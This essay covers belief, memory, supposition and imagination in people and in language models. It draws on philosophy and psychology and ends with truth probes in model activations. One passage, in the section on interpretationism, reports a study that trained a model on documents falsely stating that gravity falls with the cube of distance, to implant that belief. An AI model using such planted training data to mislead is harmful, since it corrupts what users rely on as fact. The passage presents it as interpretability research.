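# Belief, memory and imagination in artificial systems: how the states differ and whether machines can keep them apart

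## The states and three ways of telling them apart

Belief, memory, inference, supposition and imagination are different ways of having the same thing in mind. Take the sentence "the back door is locked". A woman on her way to bed may simply believe it. She may remember it, because she turned the key an hour ago and can picture doing so. She may infer it, because the alarm is set and will not set while a door is unlocked. A detective in the same house the next morning may suppose it for the sake of argument, to work out how a burglar got in. A novelist may imagine it, together with the house and the burglar. People move between these states all day and usually know which one they are in. Whether a computer program that writes fluent answers has anything corresponding to these states, and can report it correctly, is a newer and harder question.

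Philosophers separate the *content* of such a state from the *attitude*. The content is the proposition, roughly what the sentence expresses, and it stays the same if the woman thinks it in German. The attitude is the stance she takes towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P the proposition. One person can hope that P, while another fears that P and a third believes it.

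- Belief is taking something to be true, so that it guides inference and action in general and gives way to evidence.
- Memory comes in two kinds that matter here. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event in one's own past, such as turning the key tonight. Semantic memory is memory of facts, without recall of the occasion on which one learned them, such as that the back door has a deadbolt.
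- Inference is reaching a claim from other claims, as the woman does when she reasons from the alarm to the door.
- Supposition is taking a premise on for the length of an argument, to see what follows, without believing it.
- Imagining, in the sense that belongs on this list, is entertaining something in a make-believe way, without commitment to its truth.

More than one of these five states can apply to the same thought. The woman who remembers turning the key also believes that the door is locked, and so does the woman who worked it out from the alarm. "Remembered" and "inferred" describe how she came by the thought, while "supposed" and "imagined" describe what she is prepared to do with it. People can also believe that something happened without remembering it. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* gives the example of a first birthday, which most people are sure they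 had and nobody recalls. The cases therefore can't be sorted on a single scale from belief to fantasy.

### Role, origin and what the owner can tell

Three criteria separate the states better. The first is a state's *role*, meaning which conclusions its owner draws from it and how she acts on it. On the common view that a belief involves a stored representation, the representation must be available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. The woman who believes that the door is locked goes to bed, but if she only imagines that it is locked, and cares about burglars, she goes downstairs to check.

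A state's *origin* is what caused it, such as a turned key, an alarm panel, a remark by her husband or a daydream. The remaining criterion is what the owner can *tell*. This covers whether she can say, when asked at midnight how she knows, if she locked the door or only thought about locking it, and what she bases her answer on. Psychologists call the judgment of where something in mind came from source monitoring.

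In most of daily life the three agree, which is why people rarely notice that there are three. Langland-Hassan, in *What Sort of Imagining Might Remembering Be?*, gives a case in which origin comes apart from role. Someone might represent accurately what the Normandy beaches were like on D-Day, having learned it from films and news reports. She may believe all of it and reason from it as a veteran would. On most accounts she still does not remember D-Day, because no experience of hers on those beaches caused what she now has in mind. (Some philosophers deny that remembering needs such a cause, but they too accept that memories typically have one.)

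In the opposite case, the origin stays the same and the role changes. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that produced this change. The researchers filmed twenty volunteers copying simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing a table. Two days later the volunteers watched the film with two doctored clips added, which implied that they had performed two actions they had not. Many were deceived. On a scale that ran up to eight, the average rating for the faked actions was 5.93 for belief and 5.78 for memory. About four hours later the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked again. Belief fell to 2.63, about the same as the 2.83 for actions that nobody had performed or suggested. Memory fell only to 3.73, still clearly above the memory rating of 2.55 for those unperformed, unsuggested actions.

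Any remaining picture still came from the doctored film, but the volunteers were less willing to conclude anything from it. Twenty people is a small sample, and 3.73 out of eight indicates a faint memory. But the phenomenon has also been reported outside this laboratory. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,593 students in which nearly a quarter reported remembering an event that they did not believe had happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget still vividly remembered a kidnapper attacking him as a baby, years after he learned that his nanny had made the story up.

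Researchers differ on how completely a memory loses its role once a person stops believing it. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, point to strong evidence that behaviour follows belief in an event rather than the memory itself. Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022), in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, argue that people can go on feeling the effects of such memories, for good and ill. One of their participants described a vivid memory of a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, although he had since learned from a doctor that there was no metal in the eye and had realized that the accident never happened. The two positions are compatible if a memory's role is a matter of degree, as it probably is.

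Repeated checking can make a memory seem less trustworthy to its owner without making it less accurate. In the two experiments of *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, 39 and then 40 healthy volunteers operated a virtual gas stove. Some then checked the stove repeatedly while others checked virtual light bulbs, and everyone returned to the stove for a final test. The stove-checkers recalled that last check as accurately as the others did, but their recollections were much less vivid and detailed. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2019) pooled 28 experiments of this type, with 1,662 participants, and found large drops in memory confidence.

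They also found small, unexpected drops in accuracy, so the separation between confidence and memory is not complete. In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty*, Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach (2024) had 77 women check either parts of their own bodies or parts of a toy truck for seven and a half minutes. Certainty about which body part they had last inspected fell only among the body-checkers, and recall did not measurably change in either group. But about 95 per cent of answers were right, and such an easy test could hardly have detected a slight loss. Still, the loss of confidence across these studies is far larger than any loss of memory, so someone who has checked a lock six times may remember the last check very well and still doubt that memory.

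The opposite error also occurs. According to research reviewed in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, people who vividly imagine many actions can become confused about which ones they performed. A clear mental picture of turning the key is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that one turned it.

### Two senses of "imagining"

The word "imagining" has caused more confusion than the other four. The definition above is of *attitudinal* imagining, the make-believe stance. *Constructive* imagining is assembling a representation of a scene or event from stored parts, whatever attitude one then takes to it. For example, the woman in bed may wonder whether an arm could reach the bolt through the cat flap. She puts together a picture of the flap, the arm and the bolt, and sees that the distance is too great. She reaches this conclusion by constructive imagining,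 but she believes it, so she is not imagining it in the attitudinal sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) credits this distinction to the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, along with a further sense in which imagining is just having mental imagery. Imagining in that sense also leaves open whether the person believes what they imagine. For example, someone who reads a news alert that King's College is on fire may picture the flames and believe they are real.

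People argue past one another when they mix the senses of "imagining", as in a current dispute about memory. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian holds that remembering is simply imagining the past. Sarah Robins objects that the attitudes differ. If I seem to remember getting a piano for my birthday, I take it that I got one, but I don't if I imagine getting a piano instead of a bicycle. This is true, but Langland-Hassan observes that Michaelian already accepts it, since on his theory a memory is supposed to represent what actually happened and is defective when it doesn't. Michaelian's claim is that the process that puts the remembered scene together is constructive imagining, so an objection about attitudinal imagining doesn't affect it.

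Robins, whom Liao quotes in a commentary on the debate, thinks the two camps talk past each other because one is discussing a passing mental state and the other the brain system that produces it. Either way, "memory is imagination" may be a serious hypothesis about construction, but it is plainly false as a claim about attitude.

The same mistake is easy to make about artificial systems. A language model constructs every sentence it writes, including the accurate ones, but this does not show whether it treats its answers as make-believe or as true.

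### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the back door is", it might give most of the probability to "locked" and "open". Software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Engineers call this process next-token prediction. An answer of several paragraphs takes many hundreds of these steps.

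The probabilities depend on the *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and store what the model has learned. In the main phase of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. What the model has learned about door locks or French cities is spread across the weights, so an engineer can't look it up in a list of sentences.

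Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as examples of good answers, or by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly. Fine-tuning turns a program that will continue any text into an assistant that answers questions, and it does so by changing the same weights that store everything else the model has learned.

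The *context* is the text a model can read while it answers. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents they supply and the model's own output so far. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the context grows with every token. The *activations* are the internal numbers that the model computes from the weights and the context.

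In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this machinery with an old distinction between standing and currently active attitudes. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though she is not using the belief. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, standing attitudes would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations. He also points out that an investigator may establish that a model represents some proposition and still not know whether it is represented as a goal, a belief, a probability or a supposition, which greatly affects how the model behaves.

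Some readers will object to saying that a machine has beliefs. Chalmers allows for this by speaking of *generalized* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents one temperature and is set to reach another. In this broader sense, we can ask what role a represented claim plays in a system, and where the claim came from, without first settling whether the system has a mind.

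Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning goes into the context, so later tokens can depend on it, much as a person doing long division depends on the figures already on the paper. An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it use tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a query to a door sensor. The program runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Some agents also save notes to a file and read them back days later.

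Suppose a householder asks such an agent how an intruder got in, and the reply includes the sentence "the lock bolts itself after thirty seconds". The sentence could have arisen in four ways, and its wording would be the same in each. It may come from the weights, if the training text included the manufacturer's manual. The agent may have worked it out from the times in the door's log. The householder may have offered it as an assumption three messages earlier. Or the agent may have produced it only because similar sentences are common in similar answers.

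Nothing built into those words marks which case it is. The software does mark some boundaries in the context, such as where a user's message stops and a tool's result begins, but these show who supplied a block of text, not the status of the claims inside it. Probabilities are a poor substitute, because "thirty" may be a likely token either because the manual gave that figure or because people often write numbers like thirty about locks. A model can add "as I recall" or "assuming that", and may well be right, but it generates those words by the same process as the rest, and next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that they match where the claim came from. If the agent then saves the sentence to its notes without such a qualifier, the next session begins with a claim about a lock and no record of whether anyone checked it.

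## Believing and imagining

A woman can believe that the back door is locked or merely imagine it, and the content of her thought is the same either way. The philosopher David Hume tried to say what differs in "Of the nature of the idea or belief", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He pictures a companion who tells him that Caesar died in his bed. Hume doesn't believe the claim, but he understands it and forms all the same ideas as his companion, so the difference between them cannot lie in the ideas. Adding the idea of existence doesn't explain the difference either, because for Hume, thinking of a thing and thinking of it as existing are the same thought.

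Hume held that only an idea's "force and vivacity" can change without making it an idea of something else, as a colour can grow brighter and remain the same shade. He concluded that belief must be extra liveliness, and defined it as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression", meaning an impression now present to the senses or the memory. As evidence, he compared two readers of the same book. The reader who takes it for true history enters more deeply into the characters' friendships and enmities than the one who reads it as fiction.

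Many novel readers will doubt that belief is a matter of vividness, and the problem extends beyond fiction. A woman lying awake may picture a burglar on the stairs, down to his boots, without believing he is there. She may also believe that her insurance runs until March without any picture or feeling at all. If vividness made a thought a belief, she would believe in the burglar and merely entertain the thought about her insurance.

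Hume revised the theory in an appendix. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* (Jacovides, 2024) treats the revision as a response to a counterexample. In the revised theory, belief differs from fiction in how it feels. Hume describes the feeling as "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", but admits that he cannot explain it perfectly. This is only a small advance, but he adds that the feeling makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions". That is a claim about what beliefs do, and it can serve as the basis for a theory.

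### A separate store for pretence

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich give an account of pretending that they think also serves as a theory of imagination. They begin from the common view that a belief is a stored representation, an internal item that stands for some state of affairs and is available for reasoning and planning. They draw the stored beliefs as a "Belief Box" and the desires as a "Desire Box". Each box is shorthand for a group of states that share a pattern of causes and effects, not for a place in the brain.

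They add a "Possible World Box" to these. It holds representations of how things would be if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true.

Suppose a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. The premise "this is a telephone", where "this" refers to the banana, goes into the Possible World Box. Very little follows from that premise alone, so the child also needs what she knows about telephones. The theory provides this knowledge by letting all her beliefs into the box. This immediately creates contradictions, because she believes the object is a banana.

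Nichols and Stich solve this problem with the UpDater, a mechanism that people also need outside pretence. When someone hears that a president has been assassinated, the UpDater changes a large number of their beliefs within moments. In pretence, it treats the premise as if it were news and removes or alters whatever conflicts with it. The child then reasons as usual from what remains, and concludes that one end of the object goes by her ear and the other by her mouth.

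The same mechanism can process both pretences and beliefs only if they are in the same *code*. When ten college students acted out scenes for Nichols and Stich, one pretend cashier took $20 in play money for a $4.85 order and handed back $15.15, so the cashier could apparently subtract as well in pretence as in a shop. *The power of possibility* reports more systematic evidence for shared inference. Children who had learned something new about a causal system drew very similar conclusions in pretend play and when reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. Those who followed the causal rules in play also did better at this reasoning, even after the researchers controlled for age, general development and executive function (roughly, self-control).

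Inference doesn't determine many of the details people invent when they pretend. In one pretend restaurant, a diner asked for a sharper knife, and the student playing the waiter brought him a two-handed Japanese sword, then pretended to behead a guest with it by accident. Nothing in the idea of a restaurant implies this. To explain such details, the theory includes another component, the Script Elaborator, though its inventors admit that they have no detailed account of how it works.

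The remaining question is why pretending leads people to act. Nichols and Stich answer that the pretender has a real desire to behave somewhat as she would if the premise were true, and real beliefs such as "if this were a telephone, I would hold it to my ear". One student who was pretending to hear a burglar in the basement picked up the telephone and dialled 911, but took care that the call did not go through. A rival account holds that pretence puts a special "imaginary" belief straight into the Belief Box and the person acts on it. The student's precaution is hard to explain on that account, because someone acting on a belief that there was a burglar would want the police to come.

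*Quarantine* means keeping what a person supposes or imagines from changing what she believes and does. The child who pretends to talk to her father on a banana does not afterwards believe that she spoke to him. On this theory, she doesn't because "I am speaking to Daddy" was never in her Belief Box. This explanation is thin because it leaves open what keeps the boxes apart, and "UpDater" is largely a label for a process that nobody can yet explain.

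The theory is very useful, however, as a description of what has to pass between the boxes. The child has to draw on her beliefs when she pretends. She must then remember that she pretended something without coming to believe it. Young children remember their pretending well. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter in which all the three- and four-year-olds remembered what they had pretended, although most of the three-year-olds could not report a false belief they had held earlier.

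### The tea party

Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Alan Leslie, who asked in 1987 why pretending does not bring a small child's understanding of the world "crashing down". For example, a two-year-old may still be learning what telephones are when her mother hands her a banana and pretends it is one.

In Leslie's best-known experiment, ten children aged between two and three each pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle at a pretend tea party. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back beside the other, then asked the child to point to the full cup and to the empty cup. Both cups had been empty throughout. All ten children pointed correctly, which would happen by guesswork about once in a thousand times. Later in the game, the experimenter scooped a dry cup through a "bath" of toy bricks and asked what was in it, and nine of the ten said water.

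The child who calls the upturned cup empty is saying something true, but she is still pretending. She got the answer by applying what she knows about liquids and upturned cups to a pretended pouring. She could not have got it by looking, because the other cup is also empty. Since a pretence can be true and a belief can be false, checking them against the facts does not show which is which.

Leslie explained quarantine by proposing that the child's mind puts pretended content in something like quotation marks, as in *I pretend of this empty cup, "it is full"*, rather than in a separate box. Her inference mechanism checks for contradictions within the quoted content and within the unquoted content, but never between the two. So she can pretend that the empty cup is full without contradiction, but not that it is both full and empty.

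Both theories predict that the child at the tea party will point to the right cup, so her choice doesn't favour either one. The theories differ on what she needs in order to play. On Leslie's theory, she must have some grasp, however simple, of what pretending is. Nichols and Stich think that a young child can pretend without any beliefs about pretence.

In 2024 the researchers Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye ran a version of the tea party with Kanzi, a 43-year-old bonobo who could communicate with graphic symbols. Orie (2026), in *Bonobos are capable of pretend play, just like human children*, reports that he chose the cup still "containing" pretend juice 68 per cent of the time. Because he might have thought there was real juice in it, the researchers also offered him a cup of real juice beside a cup of pretend juice and asked which he wanted. He took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials.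 This second test is a direct test of quarantine, because it checks whether the pretend juice affects what he does when he wants a drink.

Kanzi passed, though not perfectly. The comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello, quoted in The Independent's *Do apes have imagination?*, is less convinced than the researchers. He distinguishes imagining juice going into a cup from keeping up the pretence that it is real, and says that to be convinced he would need to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour something. Kanzi is also only one bonobo, and was raised among humans, so his results can't settle much about apes in general.

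### Tests for belief

Van Leeuwen (2014) gives three marks of what he calls factual belief, and each suggests a way for an observer to test whether a person or animal is believing something or imagining it.

A factual belief guides action in every practical setting where it is relevant. A child pretending that a banana is a telephone acts on "This is a telephone" only while the game lasts. She acts on "This is a banana" when she is hungry and also during the game, since she doesn't expect anyone to answer. To test whether she factually believes a claim, we can change the setting, keep the claim relevant and see whether it still affects what she does.

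Factual beliefs also guide the other attitudes. The child uses her beliefs about liquids to work out what happens at the pretend tea party, but she doesn't change those beliefs to fit the game. An experimenter can look for this influence by introducing a claim in one context and checking whether its consequences affect reasoning about something else, including reasoning that starts from a different assumption.

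The remaining mark of belief is that evidence can weaken it. If someone shows the child that the banana has no wires and tastes of banana, the child can keep pretending it is a telephone, but a child who really believed it was one should begin to doubt it. This is the least reliable of the tests on its own, because people also resist evidence against things they plainly believe. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that caffeine is bad for them. Someone who dismisses evidence may be defending a belief, or may never have regarded the claim as factual. Van Leeuwen argues that much religious commitment is of the second kind. His thesis is contested, but the tests do not depend on it.

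The philosopher David Velleman doubts that belief's role in action distinguishes it from imagining, because he thinks the two can motivate in the same way. Imagining moves the child to lift the banana, much as belief moves a caller to lift a telephone. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, replies that "disposing someone to behave as if P were true" is too loose a description to identify a single role, so two states can fit it and still motivate differently. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, argues that beliefs determine whether and when a person acts on what she imagines. For example, the student with the telephone believed there was no burglar, and that belief limited what she did about the imaginary one.

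Velleman proposes that belief aims at truth. Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing, assuming and imagining that P all involve regarding P as true, which they call "accepting" P. Other philosophers use "accepting" only for treating something as true within one task or context. For Shah and Velleman, to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as an acceptance that is regulated for truth, and as correct if and only if P is true. The believer need not have this aim in mind; her perception and reasoning mostly adjust her beliefs without her trying.

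One sign of the difference is that people can imagine or assume things at will, whatever they take the truth to be, but apparently cannot believe at will, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains. A man offered £100 to imagine that it is raining can do so at once, but if he can see the sunshine, he cannot make himself believe it for the same reward.

But imagining has standards too. A child who points to the upright cup and calls it empty has made a mistake in the game. Belief differs in that its standard is the actual world. An observer will see this mostly in the way beliefs change in response to evidence. On Velleman's account, surviving clear disproof is a defect in a belief but not in an imagining.

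### Trembling, delusion and the cases between

A visitor to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, can be quite sure that it will hold her and still tremble. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) introduces the term *alief* to explain such reactions. An alief is a bundle of associated representation, feeling and behaviour that something in a person or her surroundings sets off. On the Skywalk, it might combine the representation of a long drop with fear and a step back. Alief is more primitive than belief or imagination, and it triggers behaviour directly, without needing a desire.

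Van Leeuwen's tests imply that the visitor does not believe the glass will break. She won't infer that the people ahead of her are about to die, and an engineer's report won't stop her knees shaking. This conclusion holds whether or not psychology needs a new category. *Overactive (and Underactive) Imagination* discusses similar cases, such as someone who denies that ghosts exist but avoids the graveyard at night, or who claims to know that the oven is off but goes to check. It attributes some of these cases to imagination rather than half-belief.

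Gendler uses the term *imaginative contagion* for a related phenomenon, in which merely imagining something can have effects that one would expect only from believing or perceiving it. Nichols and Stich's examples include men whose heart rate rose when they imagined their partner having sex with someone else, and a four-year-old who refused to pretend that a monster was coming because it was "too scary". A single code for beliefs and imaginings would explain this. If the emotions respond to the Possible World Box much as they respond to the Belief Box, an imagined monster will frighten the child even if the child never believes in it. Quarantine in people is therefore selective, and a raised heart rate in response to something imagined does not show that quarantine has failed.

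Delusions are harder to classify, because the tests give conflicting results. *Imagination and delusion* describes a man who claims that an alien replica has replaced his wife, yet who may show little concern about living with it or about what has happened to her. On a view associated with Gregory Currie, such a patient imagines that she has been replaced and mistakes his imagining for a belief, which would be a failure of self-knowledge. Noordhof's *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* distinguishes two versions of this kind of view. On the strong version, a state other than belief is essential to delusion, while on the weak version such a state features only in some cases. The weak version is easier to defend, because some patients do act on their delusions.

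Andy Egan suggests that the deluded state lies between belief and imagination and plays part of the role of each. Such an in-between state is usually called "bimagining". On this view, the marks of belief normally occur together but separate in delusion. A blogger objects in *bimagining, pimagining* (2016) that belief and imagination are not independent ingredients that can be mixed. Imagination, the blogger argues, exists only in contrast with a grasp of reality, so only a creature capable of one is capable of the other. A delusion might then be a partial collapse of that contrast rather than a blend. That may well be true of some patients, but it does not rule out intermediate states in someone who has both capacities.

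The philosopher Marga Reimer suggests that delusions may be odd beliefs, as penguins are odd birds. Her opponents can reply that delusions only resemble beliefs, as whales resemble fish but are mammals. Biologists can classify penguins and whales by ancestry, but there is no comparable test for attitudes. Describing what the man does is more informative than classifying his state. He asserts the claim sincerely, fails to act on it where it matters and does not give it up when shown evidence.

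### The argument for a continuum

Susanna Schellenberg uses absorption in make-believe to argue that belief and imagining differ only in degree. Sinhababu discusses her view and Egan's in *Imagination and Belief*.

1. A person who becomes immersed in a pretence, such as an actor in a long role, can pass gradually from imagining that P to something very like believing it.
2. At some points on the way, her state has part of the role of each.
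3. If the mind kept beliefs and imaginings in separate boxes, P would have to jump from one box to the other, with nothing in between.
4. So a single box, whose contents vary by degree from imagining to belief, describes the mind better.

A defender of two boxes can dispute the first premise, because immersion may gradually change a person's attention without changing his beliefs. A man absorbed in a film stops thinking about the cinema, but he still believes he is in one, and he will head for the exit if the fire alarm sounds.

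The third premise relies on too literal a reading of the boxes. Nichols and Stich say that states in the same box can differ in significant and systematic ways, since the box only marks a shared cluster of causes and effects. A representation can have most of these causes and effects, or have them only weakly, and count as an atypical belief. A gradual change from one state to another also doesn't show that the two are the same kind of thing, since day changes gradually into night and the two are still different.

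Schellenberg's argument succeeds against the view that every state is clearly either belief or imagination, but it is weaker against the view that most states are. Its examples are actors, children deep in a game and psychiatric patients. If nearly all other states sit close to one end of the continuum or the other, the continuum differs little from a division into two categories.

### Imagining without a separate attitude

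In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) rejects an assumption shared by both sides of this debate, that imagining is a special attitude to be put in a box or on a scale. He argues that what people call imagining consists of beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, though imagining P is not the same as believing P. The child at the tea party believes that *if* both cups had held tea, the upturned one would now be empty, and she wants to act accordingly, but she doesn't believe that either cup held tea. Nichols and Stich already need those conditional beliefs and that desire to explain why she acts, so their Possible World Box may be unnecessary.

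In *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, Chasid objects that imaginings function differently from these ordinary attitudes, and he relies on two types of case. Some imaginings are spontaneous. A woman on a bus may find herself picturing her house on fire without wondering what would happen if it burned. Others arise in response to fiction. A reader who learns from a plot summary that the heroine dies can believe that she dies in the novel without having any of the response that the novel itself produces.

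The reduction looks strongest for deliberate pretence and hypothetical reasoning, which involve answering a question, and weakest for daydreams, which don't. Even where it works, it complicates testing, because an experimenter has to be exact about which claim is being tested. For the child, "this cup held tea" fails all three of Van Leeuwen's tests, while "if it had held tea, it would now be empty" passes them.

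Van Leeuwen's three tests can be applied to machines, because an experimenter can change a system's setting, its assumptions and its evidence and watch what it does. Hume's feeling of belief, by contrast, gives the experimenter nothing to measure, and Velleman's aim at truth can be tested only through how a system revises its claims.

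## Believing and playing a part in language models

A language model asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun will say that it does, but if it is first told to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. The second answer is a performance. The first may express a belief, or it may also be a performance, in which the model plays a helpful assistant. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which it is, and several recent experiments bear on the dispute.

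### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot's ordinary answers are also a performance, and that "it is role-play all the way down". They distinguish the *simulator*, which is the model together with the software that picks tokens and the chat window, from its *simulacra*, the characters it produces, including Aristotle and the helpful assistant. A character can appear to have beliefs if the performance is convincing, but they think it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the system that produces it.

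The role-play view explains how the same weights can produce contradictory assertions an hour apart without any change of mind. It also lets people describe models in human terms "with a degree of impunity", as Shanahan notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). Saying that a model's Aristotle character believes the Earth is motionless need not imply more than saying that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer.

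One objection to the role-play view is that pretending normally depends on believing. On Nichols and Stich's theory, a child can't pretend that a banana is a telephone without using what she knows about telephones. A model playing Darwin in 1882 likewise has to use information about Victorian biology, and enough about later biology to leave DNA out. Such information shapes every part the model plays without being specific to any of them, so it seems to function much like a belief. A defender of the role-play view can reply that an encyclopaedia also contains information but has no beliefs. However, an encyclopaedia can't use its information to work out what Darwin would have said about a question it doesn't cover.

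Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing at agency and having it "starts to look a little moot" once a system can affect the world through tools such as email. Unlocking a door, for example, has the same effect whether or not the agent is playing a burglar.

### Belief as the best prediction

Interpretationists think it is a mistake to look inside a system for a belief behind its performance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if the best way to predict what it does is to treat it as having that belief and suitable goals. Many experimenters borrow this view for practical purposes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use "belief" as shorthand for what they measure, and say they do so in Dennett's spirit.

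Interpretationism requires a best set of beliefs to attribute, and with language models there sometimes isn't one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model then used the cube when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that made the same claim and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the claim as false. An observer who attributes the belief to the model will predict the physics answers correctly and the critique incorrectly, and an observer who denies the belief will do the reverse.

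An interpretationist can answer that this model has no definite belief about gravity, which is probably right. But the evidence for that answer came from deliberately asking about one claim in two very different ways. Ordinary conversation would not have revealed the problem, and it won't reveal which of the model's other assertions also lack a definite belief behind them.

### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

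Other researchers study models' internal representations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief.

- *Accuracy*: it should generally be right on subjects where the model has had a good chance to learn the truth.
- *Coherence*: it should fit together across related statements, so that a model which represents a statement as very probable represents its negation as improbable.
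- *Uniformity*: the same kind of representation should serve for cities, medicines and anything else.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it when producing answers.

Accuracy and coherence are not enough to identify a belief representation, even with a clever search method, because a large network contains so many patterns that some will meet both conditions by chance. Herrmann and Levinstein expect to find many structures that are approximately coherent. Uniformity across subjects helps because a representation found with statements about cities could then reveal what the model believes about medicines. Uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle.

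Uniformity is also the easiest condition to dispute. A model that had one pattern for geography and another for medicine would fail it, even if both patterns were accurate, coherent and in constant use, yet it's hard to see what such a model would lack that a believer has. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that their requirements depart from some popular definitions of belief, and that many philosophical accounts need no internal representation. They defend uniformity as a reasonable requirement when looking for a single representation of belief. A model that fails the condition may therefore still have beliefs, either in several places or in no particular place.

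### How a truth probe works

The usual instrument for this search is a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. To build one, a researcher collects statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and runs each one through the model. At a chosen layer, usually at the last token, she records the activations as a list of numbers, **h**. In a small model this list has a few thousand entries. The probe turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

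*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

**w** is a list of weights, one for each entry in **h**. The dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until true statements score near 1 and false statements near 0, without changing the language model. **w** is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far **h** lies along that direction.

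Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. A probe like this can then score statements that were not in its training data, so it seems to offer a way to check what a model represents as true without relying on the model's output.

The probe's score is not a probability that the model assigns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or just that the probe is bad at classifying this sort of statement.

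### What a probe may be reading

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones learns whatever feature separates them best, which may not be belief. True sentences also tend to be more probable as text. A model's training text probably contains "Paris is the capital of France" thousands of times and "Lyon is the capital of France" hardly ever, so a probe could tell them apart by how expected each sentence is.

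A probe might also detect coherence. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave the small model Gemma 3 4B 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, with sensible sentences for comparison. A probe on the model's middle layers separated coherent from incoherent sentences with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.54 for a classifier that only counted tokens. This is a very small study of one model, and self-contradiction wouldn't explain the results of the usual truth probes, since a false sentence about a city's location doesn't contradict itself. But the study does show that activations carry information about how coherent a sentence is, and a sentence can also conflict with other things the model has learned.

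Common opinion is the hardest alternative to exclude, because people supply the labels. If nearly every statement labeled true is also widely accepted, a probe cannot learn the difference between what the model takes to be true and what people generally say. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate a related problem with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can check a map and label it false, but if the model has learned nothing about Bissau, the label reflects only the researcher's knowledge.

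Researchers can at least test whether a model uses the direction that a probe has found. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished sentences like "The city of Riga is in", shifted the model's activations along the truth direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the right ending than that of a random ending of the same length. The standardized effect was 0.439 for their best probe and 0.155 for a common, simpler kind. So the best probe's direction helps produce the model's answers, which meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. The result doesn't rule out that the direction tracks common opinion instead of truth, because a model that completed sentences with whatever people usually say would also respond to the shift.

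### Neither true nor false

A two-way probe also can't register ignorance, because it treats truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line. A statement that moves away from "true" must move towards "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this assumption on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights each. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, as well as statements about things that don't exist and that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

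Two-way probes often confidently classified these inventions as true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain. The researchers then trained three separate classifiers, for true against the rest, false against the rest and neither against the rest, and combined their scores. They also used every token, since the last one may not carry the information. The combined probe did better, including on subjects that were not in its training data. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites. The cosine of the angle between them was well above −1, the value for exact opposites.

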